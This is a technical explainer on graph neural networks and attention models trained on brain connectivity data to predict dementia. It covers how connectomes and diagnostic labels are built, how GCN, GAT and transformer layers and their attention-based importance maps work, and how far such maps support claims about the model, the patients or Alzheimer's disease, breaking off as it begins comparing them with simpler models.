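# Graph Convolutional and Attention Networks on Brain Connectivity for Dementia Prediction: What Their Explanations Show

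## Brain networks, dementia labels and three kinds of claim

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a network of nodes and links, with a list of numbers describing each node. In brain research, the nodes are usually regions of one person's brain, and the links are measured connections between those regions. The model combines each region's numbers with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing, and then predicts something about the whole brain, such as whether the person has dementia. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the connections determine how much each neighbour contributes. A graph attention network (GAT) computes each neighbour's share from the data of the two regions, and these shares are called attention weights.

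Dementia is a loss of memory, language and other mental abilities severe enough to disrupt daily life. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Tewari, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that around fifty million people live with it and attributes 60 to 80 per cent of cases to Alzheimer's disease. Research applying graph networks to Alzheimer's has grown quickly. Ali, Piana and colleagues (2025) selected 73 studies published since 2018 for *Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*. Researchers often publish an importance map alongside their predictions and offer it as an explanation. The map scores each brain region or connection, using attention weights or some other method. How much it can reveal about dementia depends first on the scans and diagnoses that went into the model.

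### From a scan to a network

The usual input is a connectome, a table of the connection strengths between all pairs of regions in one person's brain. To make one, researchers first divide the brain into regions with an atlas, and Tewari and colleagues list several. The Automated Anatomical Labeling atlas has 90 regions drawn from anatomical landmarks, or 116 with the cerebellum. The Desikan-Killiany atlas has 68 regions that follow the folds of the cortex. The Schaefer atlas groups tissue by its activity in resting scans and comes in versions from 100 to 1,000 regions. An importance map cannot be finer than its atlas, and two studies with different atlases score slightly different brain areas even where the region names match.

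Most connectomes in this literature are functional. Among the 34 single-modality studies that Ali and colleagues tabulate, 18 used functional MRI and one used diffusion MRI. Functional MRI records the oxygen level of the blood as a stand-in for neural activity, typically while the person lies at rest. Researchers correct the recording for head motion and slice timing, strip away the skull and filter out signal changes that are too slow or too fast to be of interest (a common band is 0.01 to 0.1 Hz). They average the signal within each region, which leaves one time series per region, and compute the Pearson correlation for every pair:

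r = cov(x, y) / (σ(x) · σ(y))

Here x and y are the two time series, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation of each. A value near 1 means that the two regions rise and fall together, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. The estimate is noisy. Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, cut the series in one of their datasets to 100 time points. With 100 independent points, the sampling error on a correlation near zero is about 0.1. Successive fMRI measurements are not independent, so the true error is larger.

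A region's connection profile is its row of the table, which lists its correlations with all the other regions. Han and colleagues found that most graph networks for brain data use this row as the region's input features.

A brain divided into n regions has n(n−1)/2 distinct connections, which is 4,005 for 90 regions, 19,900 for 200 and 64,620 for 360. In Ali and colleagues' review, the studies that used only functional MRI and only data from the largest public Alzheimer's cohort had between 72 and 635 participants. With 4,005 numbers per person and 133 people, a linear rule can almost always separate two groups perfectly in the data used to fit it, even if the group labels are random. The connection values are also highly redundant. Han and colleagues measured how much independent variation the connection profiles contain and found the equivalent of about 26 dimensions out of 200 in an autism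 dataset, and 19 out of 264 in a dataset of young people from Philadelphia. None of their four datasets is a dementia cohort. Many regions can therefore stand in for one another, and a model may rely on one when another would have worked as well.

A correlation matrix links every region to every other, so it has no neighbourhoods for message passing to work on. Most researchers use a threshold to remove some of the connections. Han and colleagues kept the settings of earlier work: the strongest 5 per cent of connections for GCNs and GATs, 10 per cent for a network called BrainGNN, and all of them for two other models. In a 200-region brain, the 5 per cent rule leaves about 1,000 connections. They also discarded negative correlations for the GCN and GAT. *Graph Neural Networks with Transformer Fusion of Brain Connectivity Dynamics* (2025), a study on forecasting tobacco use, instead keeps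 a connection only if its correlation remains significant after a correction for multiple testing.

*Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) analyses what goes wrong when the correlation threshold for linking regions is too low or too high. Suppose that regions form communities, with strong correlations inside each community and weaker ones between them. A threshold between those two levels gives a graph that mostly joins regions of the same community. A threshold below the weaker level joins nearly all regions to each other, and message passing then pulls every region's features towards the whole-brain average. A threshold above the stronger level leaves hardly any links, so message passing changes almost nothing.

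The way researchers build the graphs can change the results. Ge, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Benchmarking a Data-Centric Design Space for Brain Graph Construction*, kept the network architectures the same and varied how they built the graphs, using scans of healthy adults and an autism dataset. On the autism data with 200 regions, keeping only the high-amplitude moments of the signal raised a GCN's accuracy from 60.0 to 65.9 per cent. With 400 regions, the same filter lowered it from 62.3 to 61.6 per cent. Researchers who try enough settings will find gains like this one, which disappear when the atlas changes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that exploring choices of region and threshold against the outcome inflates apparent performance.

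Structural connectivity comes from diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water through the brain. *Graph Neural Networks in Brain Connectivity Studies* (Mohammadi and Karwowski, 2024) describes its use for mapping white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that carry signals between regions. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them, so software can trace probable fibre paths. The strength of a connection between two regions is the number of traced paths between them, the paths' average length, or their mean fractional anisotropy, a measure of how much more easily water moves in one direction than in others.

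*Random Effects Models for Understanding Variability and Association* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between a person's functional and structural connectomes with a 360-region atlas, and 0.325 when it compared group averages. A functional model and a structural model can thus highlight different regions in the same patients without either being wrong.

Some networks use a population graph, in which nodes are people and links join people with similar scans, ages or other traits, and the model classifies each node. Attention weights in such a network rank a person's neighbours, so they do not show which parts of the brain influenced the prediction. Showing that requires another method that scores the input features.

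### Who counts as a patient

Most of the studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed use data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). According to PennLINC's *About the dataset*, this public–private partnership began in 2003 and has collected repeated scans, samples and cognitive tests at 63 sites in the United States and Canada. The other recurring cohort is OASIS-3, from Washington University in St. Louis. OASIS's *Longitudinal Multimodal Neuroimaging, Clinical, and Cognitive Dataset* gives its current size as 1,378 participants aged 42 to 95, with 2,842 MRI sessions. Of the participants, 755 are cognitively normal and 622 are at some stage of decline.

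Both cohorts rely on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), maintained by Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer's research centre at the same university. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. A set of rules turns the six ratings into a global score. In Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Table*, a score of 0 means normal, 0.5 very mild dementia, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe. Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Rules* (2021) give memory priority, so a memory rating of 1 or more rules out a global score of 0, even if most of the other areas are normal. Researchers who want a finer scale can add up the six ratings for a total from 0 to 18.

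ADNI's *Study Cohort Information* describes three main groups of participants. Cognitively unimpaired people have a global CDR of 0 and a memory rating of 0. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that falls short of dementia, have a global CDR of 0.5 and a memory rating of at least 0.5. People in the dementia group have a global CDR of 0.5 or 1. Because a global CDR of 0.5 can occur in both MCI and dementia, the diagnosis also depends on two other memory and cognition tests and on clinicians' judgement. The criteria have also changed between phases of the study. ADNI split MCI into early and late groups in two of the phases, then merged them again.

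Memory performance helps to define the diagnostic groups, so regions that support memory will probably help to separate them, whatever caused the memory loss. ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts* explains that the study excludes people whose symptoms probably stem from stroke, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. If a model is trained only to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, its importance map cannot show whether the highlighted regions are specific to Alzheimer's.

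The labels are clinical, whereas much of the field now defines the disease by its biology. Alzheimer's disease leaves plaques of a protein called amyloid-beta between nerve cells and tangles of another, tau, inside them. Under the Alzheimer's Association's current criteria, pathology defines the disease and begins before any symptom (Jack, 2025, *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer’s Disease*). Symptoms alone do not establish the diagnosis, because other conditions can produce similar ones. *From clinical judgment to biology* reports that a rival panel, the International Working Group, would diagnose Alzheimer's only when positive biomarkers are accompanied by fitting symptoms, since not everyone with positive biomarkers goes on to decline. On either view, a clinical label is an imperfect guide to what is happening in the tissue. Tewari and colleagues add that over half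 of people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis also show signs of vascular, frontotemporal or other overlapping disease.

### Present state and future course

"Dementia prediction" can mean using a scan to classify a person's current state, for example as Alzheimer's dementia or cognitively normal, or to forecast whether someone with MCI will progress to dementia. Clinicians can usually establish a patient's current state without a connectome, so the forecast would be more useful. It is also harder. Ali and colleagues list a population graph built from the structural MRI of 618 ADNI participants that was 90.2 per cent accurate at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and 73.2 per cent accurate at telling stable from progressive MCI.

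The labels for the forecast need years of follow-up. Tewari and colleagues cite an annual conversion rate of 10 to 15 per cent, with some people remaining stable and others returning to normal. At a constant rate, 41 to 56 per cent would convert within five years. "Stable" thus means that a person had not progressed by the last visit, and many people counted as stable in a two-year study would be counted as progressive in a longer one. Early versus late MCI is a different contrast, based on severity at enrolment. Ali and colleagues put results for both contrasts in the same column, so a reader has to check which task an accuracy figure belongs to.

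An importance map depends on the task the model was trained for. Regions that separate people with dementia from healthy people may reflect damage that accumulates late in the disease, and they are not necessarily the regions that predict decline in a person with MCI.

For either task, researchers test the model on people whose data were not used in training. In cross-validation, they divide the participants into, for example, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on each part once. Han and colleagues instead drew ten random splits, each with 70 per cent of the people for training, 10 per cent for choosing the best model version and 20 per cent for testing. All scans of one person have to stay on the same side of the split, because a model trained on one scan can score well on another by identifying the person's brain. This matters for OASIS-3,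 which has about two MRI sessions per participant.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when the groups differ in size. Four studies in Ali and colleagues' tables used the same mix of 99 people with MCI and 34 with Alzheimer's dementia, and reported accuracies from 69.4 to 86.7 per cent. A program that always answered "MCI" would score 74.4 per cent. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the group sizes. Both measures are imprecise when the test set is small. If a fifth of the 133 people are used for testing, the test set has about 27 people, and one person changes the accuracy by almost four points.

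### What a highlighted region could mean

Post-mortem and imaging studies have established, independently of any graph network, where Alzheimer's disease does its early damage. In Tewari and colleagues' summary, degeneration starts in the hippocampus and the surrounding medial (inner) temporal lobe, which accounts for the early loss of memory. It spreads to the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, two neighbouring areas near the midline at the back of the brain, and to the temporoparietal cortex, which supports language and meaning. The posterior cingulate and precuneus are hubs of the default mode network, a set of regions active together when a person is at rest or thinking about themselves.

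Any importance map that highlights these areas will look right to a neurologist, even if it misrepresents how the model works. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, describe this problem with two terms from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Rizzo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A map that marked the snow would be faithful but look absurd, while one that marked the dog's face would look sensible but be false. A brain model could similarly rely on an incidental signal such as motion, since patients may move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers and motion affects the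 correlations.

Rizzo and colleagues also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data and, through the data, the world. For dementia, the data and the world need to be separated too, because a difference between two groups of volunteers does not by itself establish a fact about the disease. Suppose researchers train a GAT on ADNI and the precuneus gets the highest score. In reporting this, they could be making a claim about the model, the ADNI volunteers or the disease.

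The model claim is that the network used the precuneus to reach its predictions. Only experiments on the network can support this claim, not textbook anatomy. A researcher can delete the precuneus from the input and measure how much the output changes, or build artificial data with a known answer and check that the scoring method finds it. Even a well-supported model claim applies only to one trained network. A second network, trained on the same people from a different random starting point, may rely on a different region with an overlapping signal.

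The patient claim is that the precuneus or its connections differ, on average, between people with the diagnosis and people without it. Testing this requires comparing measurements from the two groups, adjusting for age, head motion and scanner, correcting for the number of tests, and repeating the comparison in a second cohort. It does not require a neural network. The correction matters because testing 4,005 connections at a 5 per cent significance level yields about 200 false positives when nothing differs.

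A claim about the model can be true when the corresponding claim about patients is false. A network may use a region that is the same in both groups because that region's signal lets it cancel noise in another region. The reverse also happens when patients differ in a region that the network ignores because a neighbouring region carries the same information.

The disease claim is the strongest of the three and has two versions. The first is that the precuneus is a biomarker, something a clinic could measure to detect the disease in an individual or follow its course. The measurement must be stable when the same person is scanned again, work on patients from new hospitals, and distinguish Alzheimer's from other dementias. Tewari and colleagues also list the precuneus and posterior cingulate among the regions affected in vascular and Parkinson's dementia, so the last requirement is hard to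 meet. The second version is that the precuneus is part of the disease mechanism. This needs evidence about order and cause, such as changes in the precuneus that come before the symptoms and track the underlying pathology. A region can be an excellent biomarker without being part of the mechanism, just as a fever helps to reveal an infection without causing it.

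## How graph convolution and attention turn a connectome into a prediction

A graph network predicts a diagnosis from a connectome in four steps. It starts with a list of numbers for each region, called features. Message passing then mixes each region's features with those of other regions. A readout condenses all the regions into one list for the whole brain, and a classifier turns that list into a probability for each diagnosis. GCNs, GATs and transformers differ mainly in how they pass messages, and most built-in importance maps are a by-product of that step.

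### What goes in

The network usually uses the connectome in two ways. Each region's row, its connection profile, gives that region's features, and a thresholded copy of the connectome serves as the graph. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 graph-network studies of autism, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, depression and schizophrenia. It found connection profiles used as features in 58.9 per cent of cases and a thresholded connectome used as the graph in 47.4 per cent.

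With a 200-region atlas, the feature table X has 200 rows and 200 columns. The graph is another table of the same size, the adjacency matrix A, which holds a 1 (or the correlation itself) where the threshold kept a connection and a 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the hippocampus and the posterior cingulate can therefore enter the network in three places: the hippocampus's features, the posterior cingulate's features, and the link along which the two regions exchange messages. An importance map that scores only the links leaves out the correlation's influence through the features.

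### Graph convolution

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the GCN its standard form. One layer computes

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ )

On a brain graph the symbols do the following:

- H⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of region features that enters layer l, one row per region. In the first layer it is X.
- Ã is the adjacency matrix plus a link from every region to itself, so that a region keeps some of its own features.
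- D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds each region's degree, the sum of its row in Ã. If all links count as 1, the degree is the number of neighbours plus one.
- W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. It turns each region's 200 numbers into, say, 64 new ones, and it is the same for every region and every person.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

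The two D̃ terms set how much each neighbour contributes. Region j's features are multiplied by Ã_ij / √(d_i d_j) before being added to region i's sum, where d_i and d_j are the two regions' degrees. Suppose the links are unweighted and the posterior cingulate has eight neighbours, which gives it a degree of 9 with its self-loop. The factor is then 1/√36, or 0.167, for a neighbour with a degree of 4, and 1/√225, or 0.067, for a neighbour with a degree of 25. Training cannot change this discount on highly connected regions, because it changes only W, which transforms the features. When links are weighted, there is a practical reason to discard negative correlations: they can make a row sum negative, and a negative number has no real square root.

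Each layer lets the network use information from one step further across the graph. With the 5 per cent threshold that Han and colleagues used, a region in a 200-region brain has about ten neighbours on average, so a two-layer network could combine information from up to about a hundred regions for each region. Adding layers can cause over-smoothing, which Dai (2022), in *Interpretable Brain Network Analysis with Graph Neural Networks*, describes as the loss of local information when a network aggregates neighbours too many times.

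### Attention on a fixed graph

A GAT replaces the fixed share with one that it computes from the features. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first give each linked pair of nodes a raw score:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [W h_i ‖ W h_j] )

Here h_i is the feature list of the region that receives the message and h_j that of the region that sends it. The matrix W transforms both, the sign ‖ joins the two results end to end, and a is a learned list of weights that reduces them to a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 over the region's neighbours and the region itself:

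α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The region's new features are the weighted sum of the transformed messages:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_j α_ij W h_j )

None of these formulas has a term for the correlation between the two regions. In the usual set-up, that correlation only determines whether the regions are linked and supplies one of the 200 entries in each region's connection profile. The message from the hippocampus, W h_j, summarizes its correlations with the whole brain. A large attention weight from the posterior cingulate to the hippocampus therefore means that the posterior cingulate takes in much of the hippocampus's profile, not that the network relied on the connection between them, even though a brain map will draw the weight as a line joining the two regions.

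Unlike correlations, the weights also have a direction, because α_ij and α_ji are normalized by different sums. An arrow between two regions in an attention map shows which way features moved inside the model, but is not evidence of the direction of signals in the brain.

A less obvious property follows from the position of a. The score before LeakyReLU splits into two parts, a₁ᵀW h_i + a₂ᵀW h_j, where a₁ and a₂ are the two halves of a. Only the second part depends on the sender, and LeakyReLU never reverses an order. If the hippocampus outranks a visual region among the posterior cingulate's neighbours, it outranks it for every region linked to both. *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) sets this formula beside a revision by Brody and colleagues, GATv2:

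e_ij = aᵀ LeakyReLU( W_q h_i + W_k h_j )

Applying the attention vector **a** after the nonlinearity lets each region rank its neighbours differently. In an attention map from an original GAT, the same few regions are likely to dominate row after row, because the formula produces that pattern regardless of the disease.

### Attention without a fixed graph

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation, needs no graph. Three learned matrices turn the feature table H into queries Q = H W_Q, keys K = H W_K and values V = H W_V, and the layer computes

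Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d_k ) V

For two brain regions, the raw score is the dot product of the receiving region's query and the sending region's key. It is high when large entries of the same sign fall in the same positions in the query and key. The sending region's value is the message. The score is divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the queries and keys. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries the scores have a standard deviation of 8. Scores that large would push the softmax towards giving almost all the weight to one region. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1.

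A researcher can still impose a graph by setting the score of every unlinked pair of regions to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Brain models often omit this mask, so every region attends to every other. Kan, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Network Transformer*, argue that a full correlation matrix links all pairs anyway, so a link's existence carries no information. They also left the correlations out of the score because an earlier benchmark found that including them made attention on complete graphs markedly worse.

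GATs and transformers usually run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. A GAT layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. A transformer joins them and applies one more learned matrix. Kan and colleagues used two layers of four heads, which produce 320,000 attention weights for a connectome with 200 regions, about sixteen times its number of distinct correlations.

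Transformers in Vaswani and colleagues' design also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A region's own features can therefore bypass the attention step, and the attention weights do not reflect this.

### Readout and classifier

Kipf and Welling tested their network on tasks such as sorting the documents in a citation network by topic, where each node needs its own label. A brain graph needs one label for the whole graph, so a readout step combines the features of all its regions. The simplest readouts take the average, sum or maximum of each feature over all regions, but this discards information about which region each value came from. Concatenating the regions' features keeps that information but produces a much longer list.

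Kan and colleagues instead group the regions into clusters. Their readout compares each region's final features with a small number of cluster centres, and a softmax converts the results into the region's degree of membership in each cluster. Each cluster's features are the sum of the regions' features, weighted by membership. On autism data, the same transformer reached an AUC of 70.3 per cent when the readout summed the regions' features, 73.4 when it averaged them, 76.4 when it concatenated them and 80.2 when it used the clusters. The steps after attention therefore affect the prediction considerably, but an attention map does not show them.

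The classifier is usually a small ordinary neural network that ends in a softmax, which gives a probability for each diagnosis. Training adjusts every learned weight to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct diagnosis shrinks. This standard loss has no term that compares attention weights with the importance of a region, so the attention weights take whatever values reduce the loss.

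### A forward pass by hand

Take a brain with three regions, a single attention head and one number per message. The posterior cingulate attends to the hippocampus, to a visual region and to itself, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives the attention weights:

| Sender | Raw score | Attention weight | Message |
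|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 |
| Visual region | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 |
| Posterior cingulate | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |

The posterior cingulate's new value is 0.665 × 0.1 + 0.245 × 2.0 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.60. The hippocampus has the largest weight (0.665) but the smallest message (0.1). A GCN on the same three fully linked regions would give each region a weight of one third regardless of its features, so the same messages would produce 0.87.

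Suppose the same layer gives the hippocampus a new value of 0.20 and the visual region 1.00. An average readout gives 0.60 for the whole brain. If the classifier multiplies this by 2 and subtracts 1, its score is 0.20, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−0.20)) turns into a 55 per cent probability of dementia. Reversing the sign of the score would lower the probability to 45 per cent and flip the predicted diagnosis, but the attention weights would not change. The layer computes them before the classifier runs, so they cannot show whether a region pushed the prediction towards dementia or away from it.

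### Designs made for brains

Most of the named architectures adapt these parts to the connectome, and each yields a different kind of map. BrainNetCNN, which Kawahara and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the connectome much like an image. Dai describes its three kinds of layer: edge-to-edge, edge-to-node and node-to-graph. An edge-to-edge layer updates each connection from the other connections that share one of its two regions. Edge-to-node layers then merge connections into region features, and node-to-graph layers merge those features into one description of the brain. BrainNetCNN has no attention weights or region scores, so a map requires applying a separate explanation method to the trained network.

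BrainGNN (2021) builds region selection into the network. Its message passing depends on which brain region each node represents, and a pooling layer scores the regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest. The remaining regions are the explanation. A dropped region takes no part in later layers, but the network may still have used it, because message passing comes before pooling and has already passed some of the region's features to its neighbours.

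The Brain Network Transformer provides region-to-region attention weights and, from its clustering readout, each region's cluster memberships. *Community-Aware Transformer for Autism Prediction in fMRI Connectome* (Bannadabhavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) built the brain's functional communities, such as the default mode network, into a transformer. A local transformer processes each of eight communities separately, and a global transformer combines the results. The model also learns a prompt token for each community, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no region, so that the same local weights can serve all eight. The global transformer receives a combined prompt, whose attention to the 200 regions gives a map that the researchers drew separately for autistic people and controls.

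These designs all represent each scan as a single connectome. STAGIN, another 2021 design, divides the recording into time windows, builds a connectome for each, and applies attention over regions and then over time. Its map can show which regions received weight and when during the scan.

Since 2025, researchers have adapted these ideas to dementia prediction. *Uncovering Alzheimer's Disease Progression via SDE-based Spatio-Temporal Graph Deep Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) models change over years instead of minutes. It uses up to six scans per person from 554 stable and 193 progressive OASIS-3 participants, where "progressive" covers both healthy people who later developed MCI or Alzheimer's and people with MCI who later developed Alzheimer's. Because the scans were irregularly spaced, the researchers filled the gaps with a stochastic differential equation, which describes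 continuous change with a random component. Some of the signal behind the maps is therefore reconstructed, not measured.

This model's explanation is a set of learned importance probabilities that scale each region and connection before message passing. Zhou and colleagues trained six models on progressively more time points and listed the 20 regions with the highest probabilities for each. For connections, they added a statistical test and displayed the 30 that best separated the stable and progressive groups after correction for multiple testing. The region list therefore describes the model, while the connection map combines the model's weighting with a direct comparison of the two groups.

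In *Edge-centric Brain Transformer*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed attention between connections instead of regions. They tested the model on 118 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's, 117 with MCI and 76 who were cognitively normal, and on autism and attention-deficit data. The input for each connection is a time series, the product of its two regions' standardised signals at each moment. Averaging this series over the scan gives the ordinary correlation. In the first of two blocks, each connection attends only to connections that share a region with it, and in the second it attends to all connections. Each attention weight links two connections, such as hippocampus–precuneus and precuneus–posterior cingulate. The readout groups connections into 16 modules.

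Attention over every pair of connections would take a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues first rank the connections by how strongly they differ between the diagnostic groups and keep the top 20 or 30 per cent. They select them using only the training data, which prevents information about the people in the test set from leaking into the model. But the map can then show only connections with some of the largest group differences, and these would look related to the disease even if the transformer's attention were arbitrary.

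### When the nodes are people

Population graphs are less common than brain graphs. Chan and colleagues found brain graphs in 82.1 per cent of the psychiatric studies and population graphs in 7.7 per cent. The best-known early example is the method of Parisot and colleagues, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Combination of a Graph Neural Network Technique and Brain Imaging*. One table holds the similarity of every two people's image features, such as functional connections or brain volumes. Another records whether they match on non-image data such as age, sex and scanning site. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives the links between people, so a strong link requires both similar images and similar backgrounds. Graph convolution then spreads information between linked people, and the model predicts a label for each person.

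This network has no attention weights, because the similarities fix the shares. *MRC-GAT* (Khalvandi, Izadi and Chalechale, 2026), a successor for dementia, does have them. It builds three graphs over the same people, from risk factors, cognitive test scores and MRI features. It trains on small episodes, each with ten people from each of three diagnostic groups and one person to classify. In each graph a person has links from at most six others, and the GAT formula gives each of these neighbours a share of the weight. A weight of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the weight in that graph went to one participant, not to a brain connection. Since the shares sum to 1, the weight would change if the episode contained different people.

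The model also learns a gate for each person, a set of three shares that sum to 1 and set how much the risk factors, cognitive scores and MRI features count. Khalvandi and colleagues present both the gates and the attention weights as interpretable. The gates are closer to what a clinician would want to know, but a high share for cognitive scores would not be surprising, because cognitive tests help define the diagnostic groups.

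### From attention weights to a brain map

The inventors of these methods were cautious about using attention as an explanation. Veličković and colleagues wrote that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", and Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. To get a single picture from hundreds of thousands of weights, researchers store the weights for each test person and average them:

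M_ij = (1 / (S · L · K)) Σ_s Σ_l Σ_k α_ij(s, l, k)

Here s runs over S people, l over L layers and k over K heads. They then rank the entries of M and draw the largest as lines between regions. To score each region, they can sum its column of M, which gives the total attention it receives from all the others. Row sums can't be used to compare regions because each row sums to 1 by construction.

Each average loses information. Suppose a second head in the worked example had the raw scores 0, 1 and 2, the reverse of the first head's. The first head gives the hippocampus a weight of 0.665 and the posterior cingulate 0.090, and the second does the opposite. Their average gives both regions 0.38 and the visual region 0.245, which hides how strongly each head weights one of the two regions over the other. Averaging also ignores differences between the messages the heads carry.

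Weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because each region's features then already include information from its neighbours. A second-layer weight on the hippocampus is therefore partly a weight on other regions. Kan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing only the first layer's weights. They averaged these over all test participants in a study of adolescents, where the model predicted sex, and reported that the pattern matched known functional modules. These modules are already visible in the raw correlations, so a map can reproduce them without showing what separates the two classes.

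Bannadabhavi and colleagues averaged the weights over only the test participants whom their model classified correctly, then plotted the top 1 per cent, or 400 of the 40,000 weights in a table of 200 by 200 regions. The average therefore describes the model only where it succeeds and, at the reported accuracy of 72.5 per cent, leaves out more than a quarter of the test participants. Plotting a fixed percentage would also produce a picture if the model had learned nothing, because an untrained network has a top 1 per cent too.

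In a GAT on a thresholded graph, ranking all the attention weights together also favours links into sparsely connected regions, even when every region splits its attention evenly. A region with three neighbours has four senders, counting itself, so an even split gives each a weight of 0.25. With thirty neighbours, each gets about 0.03. Multiplying each weight by the receiving region's number of senders would correct this, because an even share would then always equal 1. Transformers without a mask do not have this bias, because every region has the same number of senders.

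Researchers who average attention weights over people must also decide how to group them. Averaging patients and controls together shows which links get high attention weights across the whole sample. The difference between the two groups' averages is more relevant to diagnosis, but it can be small and noisy. If thresholding leaves different links in each person's graph, researchers must also choose whether to count the missing weights as zero or leave them out.

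### Explanations added after training

Post-hoc explainers start from the finished prediction, so their explanations, unlike attention weights, reflect the readout and classifier. Three of these methods recur in brain studies, and each works differently.

Grad-CAM uses the region features in the last message-passing layer. It computes the gradient of a class score, such as the score for dementia, with respect to each feature, which measures how much the score would change if the feature rose slightly. Averaging this gradient over all regions gives one weight per feature. A region's importance is the weighted sum of its features, with negative sums set to zero. When the readout is an average and the classifier is linear, this sum is exactly the region's contribution to the score, apart from the removal of negative values. But each region's features in the last layer already include information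 from its neighbours, so the precuneus may appear important because of information that came from the hippocampus two layers earlier.

Integrated gradients goes back to the input. The researcher picks a baseline connectome x′, moves in a straight line from it to the person's real connectome x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

F is the model's output and x_i is one input value, such as one correlation. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps. The scores for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the person minus its output for the baseline. The result depends on the baseline. An all-zero baseline describes a brain in which no two regions are correlated, which no living person has. If the baseline is the average connectome of the healthy participants, the scores explain how the person's prediction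 differs from that of a typical healthy brain, which is more useful for dementia.

GNNExplainer multiplies each connection by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers, called a mask, by gradient descent while the trained network stays frozen. The objective rewards a mask that preserves the original prediction and penalizes both its total size and values near one half. A threshold then leaves a small set of connections that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. Other small sets might also be enough, especially in a connectome where many regions carry overlapping signals.

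The original method produces a separate mask for each person. In *BrainNNExplainer*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021) instead learned one mask for all participants, assuming that people with the same disease share a pattern. They tested it on functional connectomes from HIV and bipolar disorder studies. They then retrained the prediction network on the masked connectomes, so the mask became part of the model's input as well as an explanation of the model.

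Cui and colleagues compared a patient's masked network with a healthy control's and interpreted the missing connections as signs of disease. The shared mask determines which connections the pictures emphasise, but any difference between the two pictures must come from the connection strengths in each person's scan.

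## How well the models predict, against simpler methods

An importance map explains a trained model, so what it can teach about dementia depends on how well that model predicts. If a network tells patients from healthy people with 55 per cent accuracy when the two groups are equally large, even a perfectly faithful map would only show which regions influence near-random guesses. Even when accuracy is high, the map may describe a part of the network that contributes little to the prediction. In a transformer, for instance, most of the useful signal may bypass the attention step through the residual connections, and a map of the attention weights would then explain little of the prediction.

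Researchers can check for this by switching off message passing and measuring the change in accuracy, and by running a much simpler model on the same connectomes. The standard simple model is logistic regression, which gives each connection one weight, adds up the weighted correlations and turns the sum into a probability:

P(patient) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ_k w_k r_k)))

Here r_k is the correlation for connection k, w_k is its learned weight and b is a constant. The weights already form a map, and unlike attention weights they have a sign, which shows whether a higher correlation raises or lowers the prediction. The usual argument for more complex models is that simple ones miss interactions. *An Attention-Based Framework for Alzheimers Disease Classification Using Resting-State fMRI* (2026) argues that earlier Alzheimer's classifiers built on pairwise correlations revealed disrupted networks,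 including the default mode network, but could not model nonlinear dependencies between regions. Linear models do have this limitation, but whether modelling those dependencies improves predictions has to be measured.

### Simple models keep up

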